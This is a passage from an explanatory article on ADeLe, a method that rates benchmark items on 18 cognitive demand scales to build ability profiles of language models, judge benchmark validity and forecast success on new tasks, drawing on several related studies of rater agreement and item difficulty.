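The imaginary point at level 20 barely matters for a system like Llama 3.1 405B, because a curve with a midpoint of 4.3 and a slope of 1 is below one in a million at that level. But if a system gets 90% right at every level from 1 to 5, a curve fitted to those points alone would be flat, and the ability would be infinite. With the imaginary point included, a least-squares fit gives an ability of about 9.5. If Zhou and colleagues had put the point at level 15, the same answers would give about 8.

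Estimates for such systems also depend on how often they fail items far below their limit. Some of those failures may come from errors in the items. A wrong answer key, for example, lowers a strong system's score more than that of a weak system that would have failed the item anyway.

Some scales have few level-5 items to correct the estimates. The ADeLe Team's chart of the dominant slices shows 1,390 for applied sciences, but only 48 for volume, 23 for identifying relevant information, 19 for attention, 13 for mind modelling and one for verbal expression. At least eight of the 18 scales have fewer than 100, so their level-5 points have less weight in the fit and the imaginary point has more.

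Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales with another rubric, running from 5 to 10 or above, that raters would apply only to items already rated 5 or above. They think a single 11-level rubric would be too hard for both human and machine raters. They also want to add harder items, including less adversarial versions of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. They expect estimates for weaker systems to stay about the same, since those systems would fail the new items, as the curve already predicts. Estimates for strong systems could change a lot, because some items now in the level-5 slice would move up, the remaining ones would be easier on average, and the curve would have data beyond level 5 for the first time.

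The extension is overdue, because at least one model has now passed level 5 in each of the ten broad groups of scales. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports this result from profiles of 21 models on 18 scales. It also finds that the highest ability among available models has risen in nearly a straight line over time in almost every group. The most recent points on those lines depend most on the assumed curve. According to the post, estimates above 5 are weaker, and its data leave out some model families, including Claude.

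### What the profiles show about models

Abilities on the knowledge scales mostly rise with model size, while training a model to reason at length before answering raises other abilities. The reasoning models in the study, such as o1 and the distilled Qwen models, did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning, and also did better on identifying relevant information and on mind modelling. Even a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters showed gains. Microsoft, several of whose researchers worked on the method, says that GPT-5 shows similar gains, including in interpreting what users intend. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, even these models get worse as the demands rise.

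An average score hides this trade-off. Llama 3.1 405B answered 68.3% of the battery correctly, and the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is about 29 times smaller, answered 69.8% correctly, so they are nearly tied on average. Their profiles suggest using the large model for questions that depend on knowledge and the small one for questions that depend on reasoning.

The gain in mind modelling is the most surprising of these findings and has the least data behind it, with only about 300 items for each model's curve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that questions about other minds require a model to distinguish what is true from what a person in the story believes, and that writing out the steps helps with this. By contrast, small distilled models did badly on spatio-physical reasoning, so it may need both a large model and long reasoning.

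The study also found diminishing returns to size. In both the Llama and the distilled Qwen families, moving from the second-largest model to the largest raised abilities only slightly on nearly every scale. Zhou and colleagues argue that abilities show this better than accuracy does, because accuracy flattens anyway as it approaches 100%. But the finding comes from two families, one of five models and one of four, and the two largest Llama models belong to different releases, so they differ in more than size.

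Putting people on the same scales is harder, since nobody has one person's answers to thousands of items. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds, and the share of pupils who solved each one. It defined a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solve and fails the rest, and estimated that pupil's abilities in the same way as an AI system's. The best models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of scales where a comparison was possible. Real pupils in the top fifth would probably do worse than the hypothetical one, because the 20% who solve one question are not always the 20% who solve another.

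### What the ratings show about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to check benchmarks without testing any system, by comparing what a benchmark demands with what its designers say it measures. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items don't cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if its items also demand other abilities to a substantial degree.

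Benchmarks commonly demand abilities they aren't meant to test or cover too narrow a range of difficulty. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items make considerable demands on every scale except verbal expression and spatio-physical reasoning, so a low score could come from poor logic or from a weakness in another ability. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA test reasoning about time, but their items cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot separate systems that are somewhat good at it from systems that are very good.

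The ADeLe Team condensed this analysis into a validity score for each of 14 benchmarks. Each score matches the number of abilities that the benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench's 40%, for example, is two abilities out of five.

| Benchmark | Field | Items in ADeLe | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | college science | 355 | 40% |
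| OmniMath | olympiad mathematics | 1,664 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | chemistry | 1,723 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | many subjects | 5,431 | 17% |
| LiveBench Math | mathematics | 173 | 17% |
| LSAT | law school admission | 910 | 0% |
| TimeQA | time | 727 | 0% |
| MenatQA | time | 680 | 0% |
| TempReason | time | 657 | 0% |
| MedCalcBench | medical calculations | 556 | 0% |
| SAT | college admission | 410 | 0% |
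| Civil Service Examination | logic | 408 | 0% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | logic and space | 56 | 0% |
| LiveBench Data Analysis | data tables | 33 | 0% |

A score of 0% doesn't mean that law school admission questions require no logic. A benchmark can demand an ability in every item and still not count as measuring it, if all the items demand about the same amount. The fraction also falls with each additional ability a benchmark measures, and some of these are hard to avoid, since a difficult chemistry question, for example, will nearly always require some verbal comprehension.

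The number of items matters too. ADeLe contains only a sample of each benchmark, screened for quality by GPT-4o. LiveBench Data Analysis has 33 items in ADeLe, or five or six for each of the six levels if spread evenly, so a wide range would be hard to detect even if the full benchmark has one. The conclusions about benchmarks with hundreds of items are more persuasive.

These findings support the complaint that benchmark labels are unreliable guides to ability. Many evaluators sort benchmarks under headings such as "reasoning" or "knowledge" and average the scores under each heading. If the benchmarks under "reasoning" require different levels of reasoning and also require knowledge, the average mixes these demands and depends on which benchmarks the evaluator picked.

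### An alternative built by hand

A few of the same researchers had already found a way to infer abilities from one system's answers without discarding items. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a pattern of successes and failures can locate a weakness. Suppose an agent in a simulated world has to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It needs to know that hidden objects still exist (object permanence), remember where the reward went, and find its way there. If it fails, it might be weak in any of the three. If it passes other tests of memory and navigation, the weakness is probably in object permanence.

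Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model called a measurement layout. An expert draws a diagram connecting the features of each task to the abilities it requires, and writes a formula for each connection. Their simpler example comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in an arena. The layout has two abilities, navigation and vision, along with a preference for turning left or right and a noise level for variation the rest of the model doesn't explain. The reward's distance and position set the demand on navigation, and its size sets the demand on vision. The layout is non-compensatory. It multiplies the chances of success on the two abilities, because an agent that cannot move will fail however well it sees.

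A computer works backwards from the results to the abilities that would make them probable, starting with almost no assumptions about the agent. It reports each ability as an average with a margin of uncertainty. Burden and colleagues did this for 68 agents on 69 tasks. Juohmaru, an agent that solved 54% of tasks, had a navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale that ended at 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. That is a wide margin, but ADeLe's profiles consist of single numbers with no indication of how uncertain they are.

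Burden and colleagues tested whether the method recovers true abilities by using invented agents with known abilities. One team designed 30 agents and simulated their results on a test of object permanence. A second team tried to reconstruct the agents from the results alone and described about 75% of them correctly. It was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise able agent.

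Its mistakes came mostly from features that the layout lacked. The first team had designed one agent to understand hidden objects only when cups hid them. The layout had no entry for the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms, which appeared in all the other hidden-object tasks. The typical error for object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout.

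Both methods estimate a system's abilities without data from other systems. A layout can attribute a failure to a demand that isn't the item's highest, so it would handle the item with formal and natural science better than a dominant slice does. It also lets one ability make up for another where the expert who builds it thinks it should. But someone who knows the field must build a new layout for each kind of test, and every extra ability requires more items to estimate. A layout's scales also come from the tasks themselves, so a navigation ability of 2.5 is a distance in the arena and doesn't share a unit with a vision ability. By contrast, ADeLe's rubrics are the same for any text item, and a language model can apply them to a new benchmark in hours. Zhou and colleagues note that their ratings could be inputs to a model like that of Burden and colleagues.

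Neither method can detect a system that gets the right answers in the wrong way. The first team included agents it called fraudsters, which imitate object permanence by, for example, going to the last place they saw the reward. The second team failed to spot them. Such an agent succeeds whenever the reward stays where it disappeared, so only a task in which the reward moves while out of sight can expose it.

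## Do the ratings measure the abilities they name?

ADeLe's profiles are based on a language model's ratings, so they are meaningful only if an item rated 4 for logical reasoning needs a lot of logical reasoning. Psychometricians call this validity. Agreement between raters on the same item is the easiest part to check.

### Agreement between raters

Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each of the 18 scales, 900 in all, with at least three from every level. Three people from a group of five rated each item separately. When the three ratings differed by two levels or more, the raters discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise they used the majority rating. This gave a human consensus to compare language models against.

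The rWG index measures agreement by comparing how much the ratings of an item vary with how much they would vary if raters picked levels at random:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 2.92. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.33, so the index is 0.89. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give an index of 0.66. Raters who agree completely score 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

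The table gives averages over all 18 scales and figures for six of them. The second column compares the people with one another before their meeting. The other columns compare each language model with the human consensus.

| Scale | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
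| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Mind modelling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Social sciences | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's higher average doesn't show that it is a better rater than a person, because the meeting removed many individual slips from the consensus. A human rater would probably also agree more with the consensus than with two colleagues. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slips to misread terms, questions beyond the raters' expertise, cultural differences and perhaps tiredness, since rating 50 items on one scale took between half an hour and an hour.

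An average of 0.86 still allows many small errors. GPT-4o would score about this if it matched the consensus on half the items, missed by one level on 40% and by two levels on 10%. Some of its ratings also depend on the order of the answer options, which should not matter. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the old and new ratings agreed at 0.92 on average but only at 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

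The index also doesn't measure whether the ratings vary from item to item, so two raters who gave every item a 0 would agree perfectly. For mind modelling, the consensus rating and GPT-4o's rating were both 0 on 27 of the 50 sampled items. Much of the agreement there therefore comes from recognising that a question has nothing to do with other minds, which is easier than telling a 3 from a 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models whose abilities the study estimated, so it might misrate the same items it answers wrongly. Zhou and colleagues tested whether its disagreements with the human consensus correlated with its wrong answers, and found little association, with an average correlation of −0.06. But positive and negative correlations partly cancel in that average. Five of the 18 exceed 0.28 in absolute value, and with 50 items per scale, chance alone would produce about one.

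Even perfect agreement would show only that raters read the rubric the same way. Two astrologers who know someone's date of birth will agree on the star sign, but this doesn't show that star signs affect personality. The five human raters were all co-authors of the paper, so they may share an understanding of the rubrics that an outsider would lack.

One item, about a celebrity who is the subject of gossip, shows the problem. If she says nothing, people will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The question asks which of four statements must be true. Both the human consensus and GPT-4o rated it 5 for mind modelling, a level that only about one person in 33,000 should reach under the rarity definition. Surely far more people than that could see that she cannot stop the gossip from hurting her, and GPT-4o answered the question correctly.

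### Are the 18 abilities separate?

Zhou and colleagues call two scales redundant if nobody could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. Most pairs are clearly not redundant, because their ratings have low or moderate correlations across the battery. Two correlations are above 0.8, and both involve the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which correlates strongly with logical reasoning and with the scales for monitoring one's own thinking. The researchers argue that even when two scales have a correlation of 0.8, an item can be at 0 on one and high on the other.

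It may be possible to write items that demand much of one ability and little of another, but estimating the two abilities separately requires a good supply of them. Suppose a system solves every item with a logical demand of 4 that needs little abstraction, and fails every item with an abstraction demand of 4. Suppose also that a battery has 100 items with a highest rating of 4, of which 90 have a 4 on both scales, five only on logic and five only on abstraction. The level-4 slice for logic contains the 95 items rated 4 on logic, and the system solves five of them, or 5%. If only ten items had a 4 on both scales and 45 had a 4 on each scale alone, the slice would contain 55 items and the system would solve 45, or 82%. The system's logical ability is the same in both cases, but in the first its weakness in abstraction makes it fail most of the items in the logic slice.

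Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They chose items to represent existing benchmarks rather than to distinguish the scales from one another, and they suggest selecting items more carefully in later versions of the battery. Until then, the separate entries for abstraction and logical reasoning deserve less trust than, say, those for abstraction and everyday knowledge.

An item can also make demands that none of the 18 rubrics covers. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing the same skill. To test word prediction, for example, they either measured the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage or asked the model what word should come next, which also requires it to interpret the question. Across analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar, models performed worse in formats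 with more of these extra demands, and the drop was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training.

The effect could distort ability profiles. If two models reason equally well but one often misreads instructions, those failures will also lower its estimated reasoning ability. The strongest current models are probably much less affected, since Hu and Frank found that the gap narrows as models grow.

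When a rubric covers a side demand, the ratings can reveal it. RIMO, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, has one version that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its developers attributed the lower scores on the proof version to weaker mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the two versions demand similar amounts of reasoning, but that the proof version demands clearly more verbal expression and more monitoring of one's own thinking. They also noted that the two versions are graded differently, which could explain part of the gap.

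### A list of abilities drawn from people

Part of ADeLe's list goes back to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, a widely used hierarchy of human abilities with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists derived it by factor analysis of people's scores on many different tests. *A Definition of AGI*, which rates AI systems from 0 to 100%, is based directly on this taxonomy.

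Categories of human ability may not fit machines. Scores on two tests may rise together in people because the tests draw on the same mental process, or because people who learn one skill usually stay in school long enough to learn the other. Neither reason has to hold for a language model. Few people know a lot of medicine but reason poorly, but a large model trained on enough text might.

Zhou and colleagues agree that a list of abilities based only on humans would be wrong for AI. They think "reasoning" and "comprehension" are still meaningful for machines, but "working memory" and "processing speed" tell us little about them. They also reject a list based only on machines, because the population of machines is arbitrary and changes quickly. So they combined human, animal and AI research, and kept only abilities that are general and that people can understand.

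The list of abilities reflects reasonable choices that other researchers could have made differently. Zhou and colleagues divided the broad abilities into narrower ones after several rounds of discussion, and settled on four branches of science because there is no end to the possible specialities. Their scale for everyday knowledge covers athletes and local traditions, and they leave common sense, such as knowing that soup calls for a spoon, to the other scales. They call the list provisional and acknowledge that every taxonomy reflects the culture of the people who made it.

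Choosing abilities that people can understand also leaves out any ability that matters only to machines. If a system failed items because it lacked such an ability, its scores would drop on whichever scales those items were rated highly on.

### What if the rating model is replaced?

Zhou and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4o for all their ratings and expect ratings to improve as language models do, but a study of exam questions gives reason to doubt that expectation. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each with a known difficulty of easy, medium or hard. They asked language models to judge the difficulty of 217 of them from the text alone. The table shows the results for four models that were given no example questions.

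| Model | Correct labels | Hard items called hard | Medium items called easy | Rank correlation with true difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 23% | 21% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 43% | 7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 0% | 89% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 5% | 92% | 0.40 |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, rated more than half of the hard questions easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that finds a question easy cannot tell that students would struggle with it. Two of their other results fit this explanation. GPT-5's judgments got worse when it reasoned for longer, and improved considerably when the prompt told it to answer as a weak student.

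The last column suggests that much of the problem is a shift in the scale. GPT-5 ranks the questions more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it gives fewer of them the right label. A tester who knew the true difficulty of some questions could correct for such a shift but not for a wrong order.

ADeLe's raters have an easier task than the models in the exam study, because the rubrics don't require them to imagine how students would do. In the exam study, GPT-4.1 did worse when given nine example questions with their difficulties, and GPT-5 improved only a little with a few examples. Examples alone may therefore not prevent the problem. When GPT-4o disagreed strongly with the human consensus on an item's highest demand, it always gave the higher rating. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in newer models.

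The agreement figures cannot rule out a shift in the ratings when a new model starts producing them. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an rWG of 0.83. A model that rated every item exactly one level too low, a tenfold error in rarity, would therefore agree with the consensus as well as DeepSeek-V3 did.

Such a shift does no harm if the same model rates everything. If it rates the whole battery one level lower, a system's ability falls from 4.3 to about 3.3, and the demands of new tasks fall by the same amount. Forecasts can go wrong when testers mix ratings from different models. Suppose they estimated the 4.3 from the old ratings, and a new model rates a task that is really at level 5 as a 4. The forecast then changes from probable failure to probable success. Testers can avoid this by keeping the old rating model for as long as it is available, or by having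 the new one rate the whole battery again and recalculating every profile.

Models may also be poor at predicting how people of different abilities would respond to a question. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models, including GPT-5.5, to predict how well each of 793 questions from Cambridge reading exams separates stronger students from weaker ones. Within a given exam level, the median rank correlation between the predictions and the real values was 0.01, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17. The models also barely agreed with one another. Their high agreement on ADeLe's scales therefore probably comes from the rubrics, and may not extend to items that the rubrics describe poorly.

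### Hard for people and hard for machines

Rubrics based on what people find hard, even if applied perfectly, could be a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared difficulty for people and for machines on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard to estimate how hard each item is for machines. The estimates also held for newer models not included in the fit, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

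They then compared these difficulties with human labels. Depending on the benchmark, the labels included the school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the number of reasoning steps, and the kind of thinking the question requires. Most had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for machines. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither label predicted difficulty consistently across benchmarks, since the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems and answer length had one of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro.

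The MMLU-Pro result matters most for ADeLe because about a third of ADeLe's battery comes from that benchmark. Kordi and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro's human labels, including educational level, mostly had either no correlation or a negative correlation with difficulty for machines. ADeLe's knowledge rubrics also follow educational levels. If undergraduate questions are no harder for a model than high-school ones, its success rate will be the same at levels 3 and 4, and the point at which it succeeds half the time will be a poor measure of how much it knows.

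This result may not apply directly to ADeLe. The school grade of a question is a single crude label, while ADeLe rates each item on 18 scales, none of which is meant to equal the item's difficulty. A single benchmark may also cover too narrow a range of levels to show a relationship that would appear across a wider range, such as from elementary arithmetic to doctoral physics.

ADeLe's own data are more encouraging. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues took the items on which it had the highest rating and checked whether models failed more often as that rating rose. Models did fail more often on 17 of the 18 scales, and on 14 of them the correlation was stronger than 0.25. The four weak scales are spatio-physical reasoning, social sciences, mind modelling and everyday knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results to the benchmarks, which contain few items that demand much of these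 abilities. They may be right, but there is so far little evidence that items with higher ratings on these four scales are harder for models.

### Prediction as the test

Zhou and colleagues respond to doubts about validity by saying that the levels have no ground truth and that human raters are not a gold standard. Agreement matters because people have to be able to understand the scales, but the scales must also predict whether a system will succeed.

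They considered a more direct check, generating reasoning problems with more and more steps to see whether the levels rose accordingly. They decided against calibrating the scales this way because each set of problems would have its own unit and cover only a narrow part of an ability. That is a good reason not to build the scales from such problems, but a weaker reason not to test the finished rubrics on them, since a rubric for logical reasoning that gave the same level to a two-step and a twenty-step deduction would clearly have failed.

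Accurate predictions cannot show that the scales have the right names. If someone swapped the labels "logical reasoning" and "abstraction" on every rating and every profile, the predictions would stay the same. But accurate predictions on unfamiliar tasks do limit how wrong a scale can be. If the ratings for logical reasoning tracked some quirk of law school admission questions, they might predict success on those questions very well, but they would not help predict success on chemistry questions.

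## Do profiles predict success on new tasks better than a level or a single score?

An assessor is a model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed on an item before the system attempts it. Zhou and colleagues trained assessors for each of their 15 language models. Some assessors received an item's 19 ADeLe scores (18 demand ratings and its unguessability), while others received a single difficulty rating or the text of the question. Comparing their predictions shows how much the separate ratings add to a forecast.

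### How to grade a forecast

The AUROC measures how well forecasts rank the items a system gets right above the items it gets wrong. Suppose an assessor gives five items forecasts of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the system gets the 90%, 80% and 40% items right. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in every pair except the 40% success and the 60% failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, so identical forecasts for every item give an AUROC of 0.5.

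Expected calibration error measures how closely forecast success rates match actual ones. Testers sort the forecasts into ten bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of those items that the system got right. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of items. For example, if one band has 600 items with an average forecast of 85% and the system solves 80% of them, and another has 400 items with an average forecast of 35% and the system solves 37%, the calibration error is (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.038.

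An assessor can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a system gets 70% of items right and the assessor forecasts 70% for every item, the calibration error is 0 but the AUROC is only 0.5. Halving every forecast in the five-item example would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but make the forecasts far too low.

### What a level or a single score can forecast

For a single system, a named level or an average score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Zhou and colleagues treat average accuracy as the natural baseline. They did not test named levels, and the comparison would be a little unfair because Morris and colleagues designed their levels to describe a system's overall standing against people, not to predict its answers to individual questions. "Expert" doesn't imply a percentage, so it has no calibration error to measure.

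Levels are more useful for comparing systems. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the ADeLe battery right and its Babbage-002 got 10%. If a tester pooled both systems' answers and predicted which were correct using only the labels "strong" and "weak", the AUROC would be 0.87. It would be 0.52 for two systems close in ability, such as GPT-4o at 71% and Llama 3.1 405B at 68%.

A single ability estimate can forecast success on individual items if each item has a difficulty. In the Rasch model, though, a higher ability raises the forecast for every item without changing their order, so every system gets the same ranking of items by chance of success. For any one system, the ability estimate therefore affects the calibration of the forecasts but not their AUROC, which depends on the item difficulties. A profile can rank items differently for different systems, for example by putting a chemistry question above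 a logic puzzle for one system and below it for another.

Item response theory cannot estimate the difficulty of a question that has no responses yet, so Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and used that rating as their single-number baseline.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The assessor for the 19 scores is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The second assessor is also a random forest, but its input is the average of the embeddings of the words in the question. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning. For the third assessor, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to predict success from the full text.

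The assessors were tested in three settings. For seen tasks, they were trained on nine-tenths of the items and tested on the remaining tenth, and this was repeated until every item had been tested. For held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks, the training data excluded whole tasks or whole benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| Information about the item | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks | AUROC, held-out benchmarks | Calibration error, held-out benchmarks |
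|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Six of the 19 scores | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Text, fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Text, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted success as well as the random forest that used the 19 scores. For each system, the language model took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The language model's forecasts also got worse faster as tasks became less familiar, and its calibration error on held-out benchmarks was about three times the random forest's.

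The embeddings did worse than guessing on held-out benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 405B their AUROC was 0.39, so questions the model got wrong usually had a higher predicted chance of success than questions it got right. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to spurious features. For example, an assessor trained mostly on easy questions about dates might learn that words like "year" and "before" go with success, and then be tested on a benchmark where they go with failure.

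An assessor can reach a high AUROC on seen tasks just by recognising which benchmark each item comes from. Suppose a system solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another, each with 500 items. An assessor that forecasts 90% for every item in the first and 30% for every item in the second gets an AUROC of 0.81, although it cannot distinguish between items in the same benchmark. Keeping the tested benchmark out of training prevents the assessor from learning the system's success rate on it.

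Held-out tasks are a weaker test of prediction on new tasks when they resemble the training tasks. Of the 63 tasks in the battery, 14 are subjects within the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so an assessor tested on MMLU-Pro physics had usually trained on other MMLU-Pro subjects with the same format. The results on held-out benchmarks are the most relevant for a company with a new kind of work.

### The lead over a single difficulty rating

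The 19 scores beat the single difficulty rating by 0.11 on seen tasks and on held-out tasks, but by only 0.05 on held-out benchmarks. The single rating predicted almost as well on held-out benchmarks as on held-out tasks. A random forest with 19 inputs can overfit by learning combinations that hold only for the benchmarks it has seen, and a forecast based on one number has little room to do this.

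Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that forecasts are worse for new benchmarks because the 20 benchmarks in the battery don't cover all the combinations of demands that tasks can make. They expect that with better coverage, forecasts would be as good for new benchmarks as for seen ones. They also point out that the battery has few items hard enough for the strongest models to fail, which makes those models' failures harder to predict.

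The average lead of 0.05 on held-out benchmarks comes mostly from models that do not reason at length before answering. In unweighted averages across the nine models of this type, the AUROC is 0.77 with the 19 scores and 0.68 with the difficulty rating. For the six reasoning models, it is 0.70 and 0.69, and the difficulty rating did slightly better for the two largest distilled Qwen models. On held-out tasks, the lead was about 0.11 for both groups.

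This matters because the strongest current models all reason at length, and none of the 15 models is newer than early 2025. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the method's first version. Testing them on the same 16,108 items would probably not settle the question, because they would make too few mistakes. The o1 model failed about 2,500 items, while a model that solved 97% would fail only about 480, some of them because of faulty answer keys.

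The single rating was at a disadvantage because its assessor didn't receive the unguessability score, which anyone can get by counting an item's answer options, without rating any abilities. Adding that score would probably narrow the gap. But the 19 scores had less than half the single rating's calibration error on held-out benchmarks, which is an advantage when the predicted percentages themselves matter.

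Rewording the difficulty question did not change this conclusion. Zhou and colleagues wrote a second version with a detailed rubric, and it did worse, with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.66 in the three settings.

### Which of the 19 scores matter

Zhou and colleagues measured the importance of each score by shuffling its values among the items and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. The scale for calibrating knowns and unknowns was the most important, followed by unguessability, formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. These six scores, shown in the table, did almost as well as all 19 on held-out benchmarks.

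That result is slightly optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues chose the six scales using data from all 20 benchmarks, including the ones they later held out. They also warn against dropping scales permanently. When they ranked the scores separately for each family of models, logical reasoning came second for the Llama models but did not make the top ten for the distilled Qwen models. Knowledge of the natural sciences came fourth for the Qwen models but missed the top ten for the other two families. A short list chosen using today's models may therefore omit scales that matter for later ones.

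Zhou and colleagues combined the 19 scores into 11 broader ones by taking the highest value in each group, and the AUROC on held-out benchmarks stayed at 0.75. The finer divisions, such as the one between logical and quantitative reasoning, may help explain why a system fails, but they did not improve predictions for new benchmarks.

The three scores that involve no thinking or knowledge (atypicality, volume and unguessability) together reached 0.74, 0.70 and 0.64. Much of what predicts success on existing benchmarks is therefore the format, length and familiarity of the question. The other 16 scores together reached 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, so the ability ratings contain most of the predictive information, though some of it overlaps with that in the first three.

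The choice of abilities also matters. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same items using two other lists. Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals into six levels, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. A list by Miller and Tang covers six uses of language models, such as summarising and retrieving information. On held-out benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.58 for Bloom's taxonomy and 0.56 for the Miller and Tang list, both well below the AUROC for the single difficulty rating. Adding the difficulty rating to either list raised the AUROC to 0.71.

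By comparison, the choice of rating model made little difference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead of GPT-4o, the 19 scores gave AUROCs of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. Ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71, still slightly better than GPT-4o's single difficulty rating in every setting. In each case one model rated the whole battery, so these results don't show how well a mix of ratings from different models would work.

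### Forecasting from the ability profile itself

The assessors in the table never use a system's ability profile. The random forest learns from thousands of the system's right and wrong answers which combinations of demands lead to failure. Its success shows that demand ratings are informative about items, but it doesn't show that the 18 numbers in a published profile are enough for forecasting. A reader who has only the profile needs a way to turn it into a probability of success.

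Zhou and colleagues tested a formula for this that needs no training. For each scale, it puts the difference between ability and demand into the standard S-shaped curve:

chance on one scale = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

For the system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, and the chances are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The remaining step is to combine them into a single forecast, which Zhou and colleagues do with a generalised mean:

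forecast = (average of each chance raised to the power r)^(1/r)

When r = 1, this is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n chances. When r is a large negative number, it is close to the lowest chance. The full formula also includes a nineteenth term, the probability of a correct guess, which is not in the table.

| Rule for combining 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88 | Forecast |
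|---|---|
| Ordinary average (r = 1) | 0.67 |
| Generalised mean with r = 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 0.52 |
| Lowest chance | 0.12 |
| Product of the chances | 0.07 |

Suppose the task needs every ability, as a chemistry question in a foreign language needs both chemistry and the language. The chance of meeting all the demands can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one, so the forecast should be at most 0.12. If the chances are independent, it should be their product, 0.07. All three means are far too high. Even the geometric mean is about 0.5, although the system is two levels short on an ability the task requires.

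The problem grows with the number of scales. If a system exceeds 17 demands by three levels each and falls two levels short on the eighteenth, the geometric mean is still 0.85, because the 17 surpluses outweigh the one shortfall that matters.

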